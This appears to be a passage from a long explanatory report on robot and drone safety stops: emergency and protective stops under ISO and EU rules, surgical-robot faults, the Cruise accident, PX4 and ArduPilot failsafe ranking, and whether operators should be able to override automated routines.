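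A protective stop often depends on equipment outside the robot. The 2011 edition of the standard required a robot to have at least one protective stop function that users could connect to external devices, according to OPC Foundation's *7.9.1 Overview*. *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, in ManualsLib's copy of an ABB manual, describes inputs that receive signals from sensors that detect people. One of these inputs, Automatic Stop, works only in automatic mode, when the robot runs its program by itself.

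The emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), and the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), both require an emergency stop to work in every operating mode. Both also treat it as a back-up that cannot replace other safeguards. A person has to notice the danger and reach the button, which might take a second, and in that time a robot arm moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m.

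| | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A sensor or the robot's own monitoring | A single human action |
| When it works | May depend on the operating mode | At all times, in every mode |
| How it ends | The robot may resume by itself in automatic mode if this creates no hazard | A person resets the device, and restarting is a separate step |

### Three ways to remove the power

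IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sets out three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, from the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, defines them by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | How a typical arm stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed at once | Brakes clamp each joint, and the arm may leave its path |
| 1 | Removed after a controlled stop | The motors slow the arm, then the brakes hold it |
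| 2 | Kept on | The motors slow the arm along its path and hold it there |

A Category 0 stop still works if the software or the motor control is faulty, because it needs neither. However, it can be rough on the robot, and the motors cannot help slow the arm without power. Category 1 is gentler and is the default for ABB's Automatic Stop. ABB's controller uses the motors to stop the robot and cuts their power after about a second. An arm moving at 1 m/s that slows evenly over half a second travels another 25 cm before stopping, so a light curtain must be far enough away to allow for that distance.

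Category 2 lets a robot resume quickly, which matters if people walk past it all day. An emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. Sources differ on whether a protective stop may use category 2. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary, rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger. The European edition of the robot standard, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), links the protective stop to the "operational stop" in EU law, which leaves the power on as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. With monitoring, the robot can cut the power if the arm starts to drift.

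### Why a reset must not restart the robot

An emergency stop command lasts until a person resets the device by hand, typically by twisting or pulling out the button. Under ISO 13850, no start command may work on the stopped functions before the reset, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The Machinery Regulation has the same rule.

The person resetting the stop button may not see everyone near the robot. Suppose a worker presses the button and climbs into the robot's enclosure to free a jammed part. A colleague who finds the button pushed in may think somebody forgot to release it. If resetting the button also started the robot, this mistake could kill the worker. Requiring a separate start command gives someone another chance to check for people.

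The Regulation requires that the operator be able to make sure, from each control position, that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and allow people time to leave or prevent the start.

The Regulation requires a deliberate action on a control to restart a machine, whatever caused the stop. It does not reserve the restart for a particular rank or job, though it lets manufacturers limit some functions to certain categories of operator. However, a robot in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not create a hazard, so a warehouse robot can drive on once a passer-by has moved.

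### How far human authority goes

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document on a 2026 amendment. That amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, kept the date but changed how EU law treats artificial intelligence in machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. ISO 13850 dates from 2015 and is still in force, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

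These texts give people strong authority to stop a machine. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has commanded it to. ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to press the emergency stop without first considering the effects. This is sensible because a frightened worker has no time to think, but it works only if stopping never makes things worse.

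People have much less authority to make a machine move than to stop it. While someone is standing in a light curtain, the operator cannot simply order the arm to continue. This is close to a full lockout (step 4 on the scale of conflict), although it ends when the person steps out.

A technician who needs to work with a guard open can take over through a special mode. The mode must disable all other modes, the controls must require continuous pressure, the machine may run only in reduced-risk conditions, and touching its sensors must not set off dangerous movement. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the mode must activate other protection. Neither operators nor machines that learn may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard.

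The Regulation gives even less power to the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, who may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do this only if they can see, directly or indirectly, the areas where the machine moves and works, and if its protective devices are working. The machine must carry out its own safety functions even when the supervisor orders an action. A warehouse robot that has stopped for a person should therefore not carry out a remote order to drive into them.

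A remotely driven ground machine has to stop by itself if it receives no validation signal within a set time. A drone in the same situation usually flies home, because hovering uses up its battery.

These rules leave gaps. ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public, and ISO (2025), its second part, does not apply to medical or law-enforcement uses. The annex that links the European edition to EU law refers to the old directive and leaves out hazards from machines moving around. The Regulation excludes cars and machines specially built for the police. A robot in a hospital or on a street may therefore fall under quite different rules from one in a factory.

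### A person held by a stopped arm

If a robot arm presses a worker's hand against a table and then stops, it may go on squeezing the hand. In a category 0 or 1 stop, the brakes lock the joints in place, and in a category 2 stop, the motors hold them there.

A robot arm that stops slightly too late can keep squeezing a hand with more than the permitted force. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has since merged into ISO 10218, modelled a hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and set a limit of 140 newtons for a sustained squeeze. By that model, an arm that stops after compressing the hand by 2 mm keeps pressing on it with 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kg. At 250 mm/s, a common speed limit for manual operation, the arm covers those 2 mm in eight thousandths of a second.

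The robot has already stopped, so the emergency stop can't help the worker any further. Someone has to move the arm, possibly with the power off. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 therefore lists "Movement without drive power" both as a design requirement and as a topic for the instruction handbook. On many arms a rescuer can release the brakes by hand, but somebody has to support the arm first or it may drop further onto the worker. Rescuers need to know about the brake release before an accident, because they won't have time to look it up.

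The machine could also free the trapped person itself. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to start a reversal of motion, and the Machinery Regulation calls for "safeguard movements" where necessary. Automatic reversal can help at a press, where moving the plates apart always frees a trapped hand. But a jointed arm can trap a person from any side, and backing away from one person may push it into another. ISO 13850 forbids emergency stops from impairing the release of trapped people, but leaves the designer to work out which movement would release them.

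### A surgical robot that stops during an operation

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments that the robot holds inside the patient. The most widely used system, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, locks its arms when it detects a fault. The team can clear a recoverable fault with a button and carry on (step 2 on the scale of conflict). After a non-recoverable fault, the surgeon cannot overrule the stop and the team has to restart the system (step 4).

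The surgeon may have good reasons to continue, since the patient is under anaesthetic and an instrument may be gripping tissue or holding a blood vessel shut. But if the robot has lost track of an arm's position, the surgeon's next movement could cut something vital. The surgeon can see the patient's condition, which the robot can't assess, but may not notice a fault that the robot detects.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 2000 to 2013. Surgical teams interrupted the operation in 1,104 reports (10.4 per cent). They converted to a non-robotic technique in 7.3 per cent of all reports, restarted the system in 3.1 per cent and rescheduled the operation in 2.5 per cent. These shares add up to more than 10.4 per cent, so some reports must record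 more than one outcome, such as a failed restart followed by a conversion.

Not all of these interruptions were fault stops. System errors made up 5 per cent of the reports, while broken or burnt pieces of instruments falling into patients made up 14.7 per cent. The reports include 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, but a report is not proof that the robot caused the harm. The researchers counted about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 procedures, a rate that stayed fairly steady. The reports can't show how often robots stop during surgery, because hospitals do not report every fault and are least likely to report one that a quick restart fixed.

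The data also end before Intuitive launched its Xi model in 2014, so newer machines may do better or worse. The figures suggest that the surgeon's most useful protection is being able to finish without the robot. Hospitals need staff and instruments ready for that switch. Intuitive also supplies a wrench for opening an instrument's jaws by hand, which, like the brake release on an industrial arm, works when the software doesn't.

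### Robots that freeze among people

Stopping when someone comes near suits a robot in a car factory. A University of Hertfordshire researcher, writing in The Conversation, points out that it would not suit a self-driving car that has to move to avoid a collision, or a care robot that might need to catch a falling person. The Hertfordshire group has instead proposed that robots keep as many options as possible open for people and for themselves. Under this principle, a robot would usually avoid pushing people but could push someone out of the way of a falling object. The group has tried the idea in simulations and acknowledges that it still has to scale up the approach.

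Robots in crowds can also stop too often. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the "freezing robot problem". A cautious robot predicts where each pedestrian will go and looks for a path that avoids all of them, but its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose two people walk side by side, 3 m apart, and the robot's uncertainty about each person's position spreads by half a metre in every direction for each second of prediction. Three seconds ahead, the two uncertain areas meet and the robot finds no gap, although the people are still 3 m apart. In a dense crowd every route may look blocked, so the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours.

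Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions alone would not solve this, because in a dense enough crowd the gaps are too narrow even if the robot knows exactly where everyone is heading. People get through because others make room for them, and a robot that treats pedestrians as obstacles on fixed tracks doesn't account for this. In their model, the paths of the robot and the pedestrians depend on one another.

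Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested later versions of this model in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, with 488 runs among real people. At about one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human driving the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The tests support designing robots to expect people to give way, but such robots depend on people who notice them and can step aside.

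In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, describes crossing a busy street while a Starship Technologies delivery robot stood still on the ramp she needed to get off the road. The traffic light was changing, so she forced her chair up over the kerb beside the ramp. The university paused the robot trial. The robot may have been waiting to cross, in which case it had not frozen in Trautman and Krause's sense. But a robot that treats standing still as safe can stay on a ramp even when this keeps someone in the road.

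### The Cruise accident of October 2023

After a collision, a vehicle can do more harm by moving out of the way than by staying where it is. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

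The engineering firm Exponent analysed the accident for Cruise, which published the findings in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and responded by leaving the traffic lane. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor crash, since a car stopped in a lane can cause another. In this case the trigger was wrong, as it was when Matrice 210 batteries reported more charge than they had.

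The taxi had no driver, so the manoeuvre did not override anybody. The accident is evidence that a failsafe can injure someone, but it doesn't show whether an operator able to override it would have done better. A driver who had just felt the impact would probably have kept the car still and got out to look. A remote employee would have had only a few seconds to understand the camera images.

### What remote staff and emergency responders can command

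California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that the cars would stay still after certain collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In September 2024, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1777, which gives emergency services more say over driverless cars. From 1 July 2026, companies must keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency responders and fit their driverless cars with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. Responders can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message", after which it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. That may be fast enough to keep cars away from a fire, but it would have been far too slow to help the woman under the Cruise taxi.

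Relying on remote staff can also cause cars to freeze. During a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, which added to the congestion. Requiring human approval for more decisions would make such a backlog more likely.

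In 2021, before the Cruise accident, Germany passed a law that lets a technical supervisor deactivate a driverless vehicle at any time and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and if the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a low-risk state. Like the Machinery Regulation's similar rule for autonomous machines, this works only if the vehicle has detected the danger. The Cruise taxi had not detected that there was a person underneath it.

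## How drone software and drone rules rank failsafes and pilot commands

Under the German law, a driverless car has to check a remote supervisor's order before carrying it out. A drone's autopilot has to choose between commands more often, because several failsafes can start during one flight and the pilot may want none of them. The software therefore needs a ranking to decide which command to follow. PX4's ranking is the easiest to study because its developers publish both the code and the rules.

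### PX4's order of severity

PX4 treats the flight mode a pilot selects as the intended mode, which a failsafe can override with its own action. PX4 ranks every action in a fixed order of severity, and if several failsafes start at once, it takes the most severe action.

| Action, mildest first | What a multicopter does |
|---|---|
| None | Ignores the trigger |
| Warning | Sends the operator a message |
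| Hold | Hovers |
| Return | Flies to the home point or another safe place |
| Land | Lands where it is |
| Disarm | Stops its motors |
| Flight termination | Switches off its controllers and sends preset signals, which may release a parachute |

If a drone is hovering at its inner geofence when its battery falls to the level that triggers a return, it flies home instead of hovering until the battery is empty, because Return outranks Hold. Actions rank higher the more drastically they end the flight, but a higher-ranked action doesn't always do more damage. Flight termination ranks above Disarm, for example, though a drone that comes down under a parachute will probably do less harm than one that disarms and drops.

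PX4's developers illustrate the rule with a drone that has lost both its radio signal and GPS. The drone is set to Return if it loses the radio signal and to Land if it loses its link to the ground station, and it lands. Because the Land setting doesn't cover GPS loss, the example works as written only if the drone has lost both the radio signal and the ground station link.

PX4 needs a global position to return. If a real GPS failure leaves it without one, it tries to land, as it does under jamming, or descends if it has no position estimate at all. Before version 1.16, this descent required a height estimate. In the forum thread *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air [Autopilot disengaged, switching to terminate]*, a user objected that a drone without a height estimate would stop its motors and be lost. A developer replied that he had recently removed the requirement.

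PX4 uses these fallbacks only if nobody is flying the drone by hand. If a pilot is flying in Position mode when the position estimate fails, PX4 switches to Altitude mode, which holds the drone's height but lets it drift, or to Stabilized mode if it has no height estimate either. The failsafe leaves more of the flying to the pilot, on the assumption that a person who can see the drone will fly it better than an autopilot without a position estimate.

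The severity rule does not account for the drone's surroundings. A drone surveying a lake might be set to Return if it loses its radio signal and to Land if it loses its ground-station link. If it flies behind a hill and loses both, it will land in the water, although it could have flown home. The owner can prevent this by choosing Return for both links, but has to think of it before the flight.

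### Taking over from a failsafe

Before most PX4 failsafes, the drone hovers, and the pilot can take over by changing mode on the controller or through the ground station. PX4 ignores the sticks during the hover, presumably to prevent a startled pilot from cancelling the failsafe by accident, but this also means that a pilot who instinctively moves the sticks does not regain control. Whoever sets up the drone can shorten the hover to zero, which removes the chance to take over before the failsafe action begins.

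A pilot who takes over from a failsafe regains control of the drone but may not be able to resume its task. In *Unable to return to Mission mode after GCS lost failsafe*, a PX4 user describes an aircraft that began a return when its ground-station link failed. After the link recovered, the user tried to switch back to the mission, but PX4 rejected the command with messages that the switch was "currently not possible" and that there was no valid mission. The user reported that this had happened several times.

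Taking over from one failsafe doesn't cancel later ones. A pilot who takes over at PX4's inner geofence can still trigger the outer one, and crossing the inner boundary again restarts its action. PX4's developers state this rule only for the two geofences, but the battery failsafes are similar. The drone returns at one battery level and lands at a lower one, so a pilot who cancels the return should expect a second override.

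Few owners will be able to predict the result of every combination of settings and faults. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* lets anyone try them in a web browser, using the same code that runs on the drone. The user chooses the settings, switches faults on and off, moves simulated sticks and sees which action results. The simulated hover lasts as long as it would in flight. PX4's developers had proposed this approach along with a redesign of the failsafe logic, according to *PX4 Dev Call* (2022). An owner could use it to find a problem such as the landing in the lake before flying.

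### Switches that stop the motors

PX4's kill switch, the pilot's most drastic command, stops the motors. The pilot has five seconds to reverse it. After that the drone disarms, and the pilot has to arm it again to restart the motors.

Most falls last less than five seconds. Ignoring air resistance, a drone drops about 20 m in two seconds and 122 m in five. If the pilot reverses the switch after two seconds, the drone is falling at nearly 20 m/s, and one whose full thrust is twice its weight needs roughly another 20 m to stop. It would have to start at least 40 m up, and higher still because the motors take time to speed up. The Matrice 210 whose motors cut out for about a second at 84 m in 2017 still hit the ground hard. Being able to reverse the switch mainly helps a pilot who touches it by mistake and notices immediately.

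There is also a kill gesture, off by default, in which the pilot holds the sticks in a set position. Only restarting the autopilot can undo the kill.

The ordinary arm/disarm switch stops the motors in flight only in Manual, Acro and Stabilized modes. A pilot who practises with it in Stabilized mode could therefore flip it in an emergency during a mission and find that it does nothing. To have a reliable way to stop the motors, a pilot also needs to set up the kill switch and know which switch is which.

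### ArduPilot's rules

ArduPilot's rules differ by trigger. Its battery failsafe, described in *Battery Failsafe*, starts when the voltage stays below a set level for ten seconds or the remaining capacity falls below a set amount. The owner chooses the action, which can range from nothing to stopping the motors. If the owner has chosen a return but the drone has no good position estimate, it lands. The pilot can always take over by moving the mode switch, but the failsafe then stays inactive until the autopilot restarts. This leaves no further automatic protection against an empty battery unless the owner has set a second, lower threshold with its own action. *Battery Failsafe* suggests a return at the first threshold and a landing at the second.

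One failsafe can cause problems by interrupting the response to another. In *GCS Failsafe preventing emergency copter landing*, a user describes a drone nearly 1 km from home with about a minute of power left. The pilot commands a landing, but just above the ground the drone loses its ground-station link, climbs and starts to return home. The same thing happens each time the pilot tries again, until the battery runs out. *Failsafe updates for radio, GCS, and battery... plus new FS_OPTIONS parameter* describes a set of options, available since November 2019, that let owners alter the basic logic. One tells the drone to continue a landing if any other failsafe starts. The options can conflict. In *Question about FS_OPTIONS*, a user had set that option and another that told the drone to continue its mission after losing the radio signal. When the signal failed during the mission's own landing,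 the drone left the mission and switched to a separate landing mode. The user asked which option had priority.

### Who makes each choice

| Who decides | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or manufacturer | Before sale | PX4's order of severity; DJI's forced landing, which the pilot cannot cancel |
| Owner or operating company | Before the flight | The action for each PX4 trigger; the length of the hover; whether flight termination works |
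| Pilot | During the flight | Changing mode; using the kill switch; moving the home point |

Manufacturers differ in how much they let the owner decide. Skydio fixes its battery failsafe levels, while PX4 lets the owner choose almost every response. Many of PX4's responses are off by default, including those for high wind and long flights. The owner can also set a drone to return, land or stop its motors if its Remote ID transmitter fails, which may satisfy the law but protects neither the drone nor the people below. PX4's developers decided a few responses themselves. For example, if a multicopter tips over during takeoff, its motors stop whether or not the owner has enabled flight termination.

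The owner and the pilot are often different people, and a pilot may first learn of the owner's failsafe settings in an emergency. The American pilot whose drone landed in a tree at 20 per cent battery had not realised that the company used that setting.

### Deriving a ranking from requirements

Developers have mostly built failsafe logic from experience. In *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017), Quan, Zhao and colleagues argued that this can lead to mistakes, especially when several faults occur together, and proposed deriving the logic mathematically from a written list of requirements.

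One method describes the drone as an automaton, a set of states and the events that move the drone between them. The states include normal flight, return and landing. The designer classes each event as controllable or uncontrollable. The decision logic, called the supervisor, can block controllable events, such as a switch from landing back to normal flight, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a GPS failure.

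Each safety requirement then becomes another automaton, which permits only certain sequences of events. Software combines all the automata and calculates a supervisor that never breaks a requirement but otherwise blocks as few events as possible. The supervisor must also be "nonblocking", meaning that from every state the drone can reach, some sequence of events still leads to an outcome the designer has marked as acceptable, such as being on the ground with the motors off.

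Quan and colleagues drew their requirements from ArduPilot's documentation and their own experience. The main ones for a drone in normal flight are:

| Fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Radio link lost, with sensors and propulsion healthy | Return |
| Radio link lost, with a sensor or propulsion fault | Land |
| Battery low, but sufficient to get home | Return |
| Battery too low to get home | Land |
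| Fault in the inertial sensors or propulsion | Land |

The requirements also limit the pilot's commands. In normal flight, the pilot may always command a landing, but may command a return only if the sensors and propulsion are healthy and the battery can last the trip. During a landing, the pilot may resume normal flight only if the inertial sensors, propulsion and radio link are working and the battery is adequate. As with the emergency-stop rules for factory machines, stopping is easier than resuming. A drone that is landing because its battery is low must therefore refuse the pilot's command to fly on. This lockout is a deliberate requirement that anyone can read and dispute.

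The requirements can conflict when two faults happen at once. If the link fails when the battery is too low to get home, the lost-link rule, which doesn't mention the battery, requires a return, while the battery rule requires a landing. Another requirement resolves the conflict by making a returning drone land once it can no longer reach home. Leaving it out could create a contradiction or a dead end. The calculation is meant to expose dead ends before anyone flies the drone, and Quan and colleagues give three examples of badly written specifications that cause them.

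The mathematics guarantees only that the supervisor meets the requirements as written. None of the conditions for a return concerns the home point, so a drone with healthy sensors and enough charge would meet them all even if its home point were in the sea, as at Ballina. The design also leaves out the ground-station link for simplicity, so it cannot reproduce the conflict between two lost links in PX4's example. Quan and colleagues implemented the resulting supervisor in a flight simulator.

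### Flaws in the code

A sound ranking can still fail if the software applies it to the wrong information. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched PX4 and ArduPilot for logic flaws, errors that make a drone do the wrong thing without crashing its software. One program based on a language model read selected code and suggested possible flaws. A second wrote a test for each flaw and ran it in a simulator, and a third checked whether the flight log showed the predicted misbehaviour.

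The first program suggested 428 possible flaws, but testing 235 of them required hardware that the simulator lacked. The system tested the other 193 and reported 147, of which two human experts rejected 40 as false alarms. Removing two duplicates left 105 flaws that nobody had reported before. In more than half of these, the autopilot handled a command badly, for example by accepting a geofence with a negative radius. Another 29 arose because different parts of the software held conflicting information, and eight because a safeguard did not apply when it should have.

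PX4 does not reliably check a new home point against no-fly zones. In the simulated flight, the operator moves the home point into a no-fly zone while the drone is in the air, and a later return takes the drone straight in. The operator may see no sign of the mistake until the return begins, perhaps after the radio link has failed and it is too late to correct. The Vapor at Ballina and the drone at Young Harris also accepted home points that a simple check should have rejected, but those pilots had made the error before take-off.

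Another flaw undermines operator takeover. When the operator pauses a mission, PX4 can switch to Hold while its steering software keeps the next waypoint as its target, so the drone flies on. A pilot who pauses to avoid an obstacle and checks only the mode display would think the command had worked.

Two flaws concern geofences. If an operator uploads a new no-fly zone during a flight, PX4 accepts it but may continue a mission that crosses it. According to PX4's current documentation, uploading a zone triggers a new check of the mission, so the developers may have changed the code since the version that Liang and colleagues tested, or the check may not always run. The other flaw appears in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones. If wind pushes the drone into one zone, the recovery routine may move it back into the other, then forward again. PX4's order of severity cannot resolve this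 conflict because the same failsafe causes both movements, so the pilot may have to take over.

All of this evidence comes from simulation, so it shows that the errors exist in the code but not how often they affect real flights. Many of the 105 errors would matter only to someone who had entered an unusual value. The evidence also does not allow a comparison with DJI, whose software is not open to the same inspection. A failsafe is a poor defence against such errors because it is part of the same software. ArduPilot's developers warn that the standard failsafe on planes will not detect that the autopilot program is malfunctioning.

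### Tara: one click too few

In one incident, the software worked as designed but the pilot was mistaken about its mode. On 19 June 2020, a team was testing an RF Designs Mephisto, a jet-powered model aircraft weighing up to 35 kg, at an airfield near Tara in Queensland, Australia. The aircraft ran ArduPilot. After an automatic landing, the pilot moved a switch to leave automatic mode, then raised the throttle to taxi back to the hangar. When the pilot lowered the throttle, the engine kept accelerating.

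ATSB's *Loss of control during taxi, involving RF Designs Mephisto, remotely piloted aircraft* (2022) explains how the pilot lost control. The switch for automatic mode had two "on" positions and one "off" position, and the pilot had moved it one click instead of two. The aircraft was therefore still in automatic mode and still in the landing stage of its flight. In that state, raising the throttle above 90 per cent makes ArduPilot abort the landing, apply full power and override the pilot's controls until the aircraft has climbed to a set height.

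The team usually taxied by pushing the throttle to 100 per cent and waiting six or seven seconds for the turbine to respond. Doing this without fully leaving automatic mode would trigger the aborted landing.

The aircraft was heading towards the pilot and several bystanders. The pilot considered stopping it by hand but judged that it was moving too fast, and moved the mode switch again instead. This restored control, and the pilot steered the aircraft across the airfield into the boundary fence, which it hit at low speed. Nobody was hurt. This was a step 2 override on the scale of conflict because a switch could cancel it, but until the pilot tried that switch, it had the same effect as a full lockout.

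The operator had recently changed the switch, which used to have one "on" position and two "off" positions, to stop pilots from accidentally leaving automatic mode while the aircraft was out of sight. The change made that error less likely, but it also made pilots more likely to fail to turn the mode fully off. The pilot could have noticed that the flaps had not retracted and that the switch had clicked only once, but the ATSB thought fatigue had probably prevented this.

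The pilot's controller had no kill switch. Flight termination would have cut the fuel, but only the ground-station operator could command it. The operator was in a hangar, and the pilot had only seconds to act. The company later fitted two-position mode switches and a guarded kill switch that puts the aircraft into manual mode and shuts down the engine. Its crews now switch off the engine on the runway and push the aircraft back.

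### Lost link, low battery and intervention in drone law

Australia's aviation regulator had ranked the failsafes for these flights itself, because the team had permission to fly out of sight and above 400 feet. It required a "primary failsafe mode" that could return the aircraft to its launch point without climbing or leaving the approved area. It also required two flight termination systems, which would sacrifice the aircraft if the return failed. The second had to be able to end the flight immediately if communication with the first failed.

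Most drone flights need no individual permission, so general rules apply. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/945 sets technical requirements for drones in classes C0 to C6, and a separate regulation covers their use. Drones in classes C1 to C3, which include most camera drones above 250 g and go up to 25 kg, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight so as to reduce the danger to others. An automatic return can be part of this but is not required.

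The requirement for a low battery is milder. The drone must warn the pilot early enough to land safely, whether the low battery is in the drone or the controller. The rule requires only this warning, which is step 1 on the scale of conflict, so the automatic return and the forced landing are the manufacturers' additions. A function that keeps a drone out of certain airspace must not make the flight less safe, and the pilot must receive clear information when it blocks the drone. The pilot at Young Harris, in the United States, said he had never seen such a warning.

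Drones in classes C5 and C6, which are for riskier operations, must give the pilot a way to end the flight by forcing the drone down. This method must be independent of the automatic flight controls, so PX4's built-in flight termination would not be enough alone because it is part of the autopilot.

Under Regulation 2019/947, a pilot flying in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no authorisation, must be able to maintain control of the drone except when the link is lost. This rules out autonomous operations, which the regulation defines as those in which the pilot cannot intervene. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a forced landing, when the pilot can steer but cannot keep the drone in the air, because the regulation makes an exception for a lost link but not for a nearly empty battery.

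In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). It puts the duties on the pilot and does not require the drone to have a failsafe for a lost link or low battery. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the control links work and that there is enough power for the planned flight. In the air, the pilot must be able to direct the drone well enough to comply with the rules, and must make sure that it would not create an undue hazard if control were lost for any reason. A return to home can help with that last duty, but the pilot still has to choose a safe home point and return height. In an emergency, the pilot may break the rules as far as needed to deal with it.

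Part 107 normally requires that the pilot or an observer be able to see the drone. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond that range routine. It would replace the remote pilot with a supervisor responsible for the whole operation and with flight coordinators, who would monitor largely automated flights and intervene when necessary. On 3 December 2026 the final rule was still under a White House review that had begun on 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until Part 108 takes effect, companies that want to fly drones out of sight need individual approval, which lets the FAA set conditions on failsafes case by case, as the Australian regulator did for the Mephisto.

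## Should the operator always have the last word?

Drone law mostly makes the pilot responsible for the flight, but manufacturers and owners decide whether the pilot can cancel a failsafe. Pilots can cancel most routines, but not DJI's forced landing or PX4's termination at the outer geofence. Whether blocking the pilot is justified depends on how often operators are right when they try to override the routine, and on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

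### The arguments tested on accidents

The argument for a lockout has three premises:

1. When a failsafe starts, the operator is short of time or information.
2. The machine's estimate of its own condition is usually better than the operator's.
3. Cancelling a routine that was right costs more than letting a wrong one run.

The argument for giving the operator the last word is that sensors can be wrong, a fixed rule doesn't account for the road or water below, and only a person can decide that a task is worth losing the machine.

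Operators are often short of time. At Tara, the pilot of the jet-powered model had only seconds to act. But the routine was driving the aircraft towards the bystanders, and the pilot stopped it by taking over. Operators who are short of time are more likely to take over when they shouldn't, but they also find it harder to stop a routine that is doing the wrong thing. The Dutch police pilot had enough time and information when he cancelled his drone's return. The pilot at Poole lacked information about the tilt limit, but a better manual would have fixed that without taking any control away from him.

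Machines can usually measure their own state better than their operators can. The Matrice 210's false charge readings are an exception, but they are a weak reason to give the operator the last word, because the pilots were relying on them too. When a sensor is wrong, the operator is better placed to decide only if they have some other source of information, such as a view of the drone.

An accurate measurement can also lead to the wrong action, as it did when the American drone landed in a tree at 20 per cent battery. The Dutch pilot steered his sinking drone away from a road, which the landing routine would not have done.

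The harm from each mistake depends on what is underneath or nearby. The Malloy pilot near Lincoln took over from an automated mode and lost a drone that the geofence routine might have saved. Cruise's driverless taxi ran the wrong routine after its collision, dragging a woman along the road as it pulled over.

Accidents can show that each premise is sometimes false, but not how often, because investigators seldom hear about a pilot who was right to cancel a failsafe routine.

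The strongest argument for giving the operator the last word is that some tasks matter more than the machine. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) describes 114 call-outs by a rescue team in Boulder County, Colorado. In one, on the evening of 6 November 2020, the team was searching for a missing and possibly suicidal hiker, and a ranger had found one of the hiker's shoes on a mountain top. The team's Matrice 210 climbed about 500 m above its launch point before a software limit stopped it 130 m below the peak, and the hiker died.

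Nobody knows whether a higher flight would have saved the hiker. The drone was about 600 m from the cliffs, too far for its thermal camera to show detail, and bad weather was coming. But the height limit was measured from the launch point, so on a steep mountain it could stop a drone from climbing even when it was close to the ground. The crew could see this but had no way to override the limit.

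The same team often used automatic return on drones that were working properly, because it made the flight back easier. Ray and colleagues want automatic functions that pilots can easily use or ignore.

### Murphy and Woods on handing over control

In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University proposed a position between locking out operators and obeying them. They were responding to the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

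Asimov's laws of robotics rank obedience above a robot's self-preservation, so they don't allow a lockout that protects only the machine. Under these laws, a drone over a crowd could make a forced landing that the pilot cannot cancel, because a falling drone could hurt someone. Over an empty field, it would have to obey a pilot who told it to keep hovering, even if it then fell.

Murphy and Woods objected that robots cannot reliably recognise people or judge what will harm them. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of the rescue-robotics group CRASAR, Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met Asimov's first law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided sources of heat, including people. Legally, a robot is also a product, so Murphy and Woods placed responsibility for safety on the people who build and deploy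 it.

Murphy and Woods thought that many expensive robots protected themselves too little. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot works through a poor interface with a time delay, and may be tired or under stress. They compared a robot that depends entirely on such an operator to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck.

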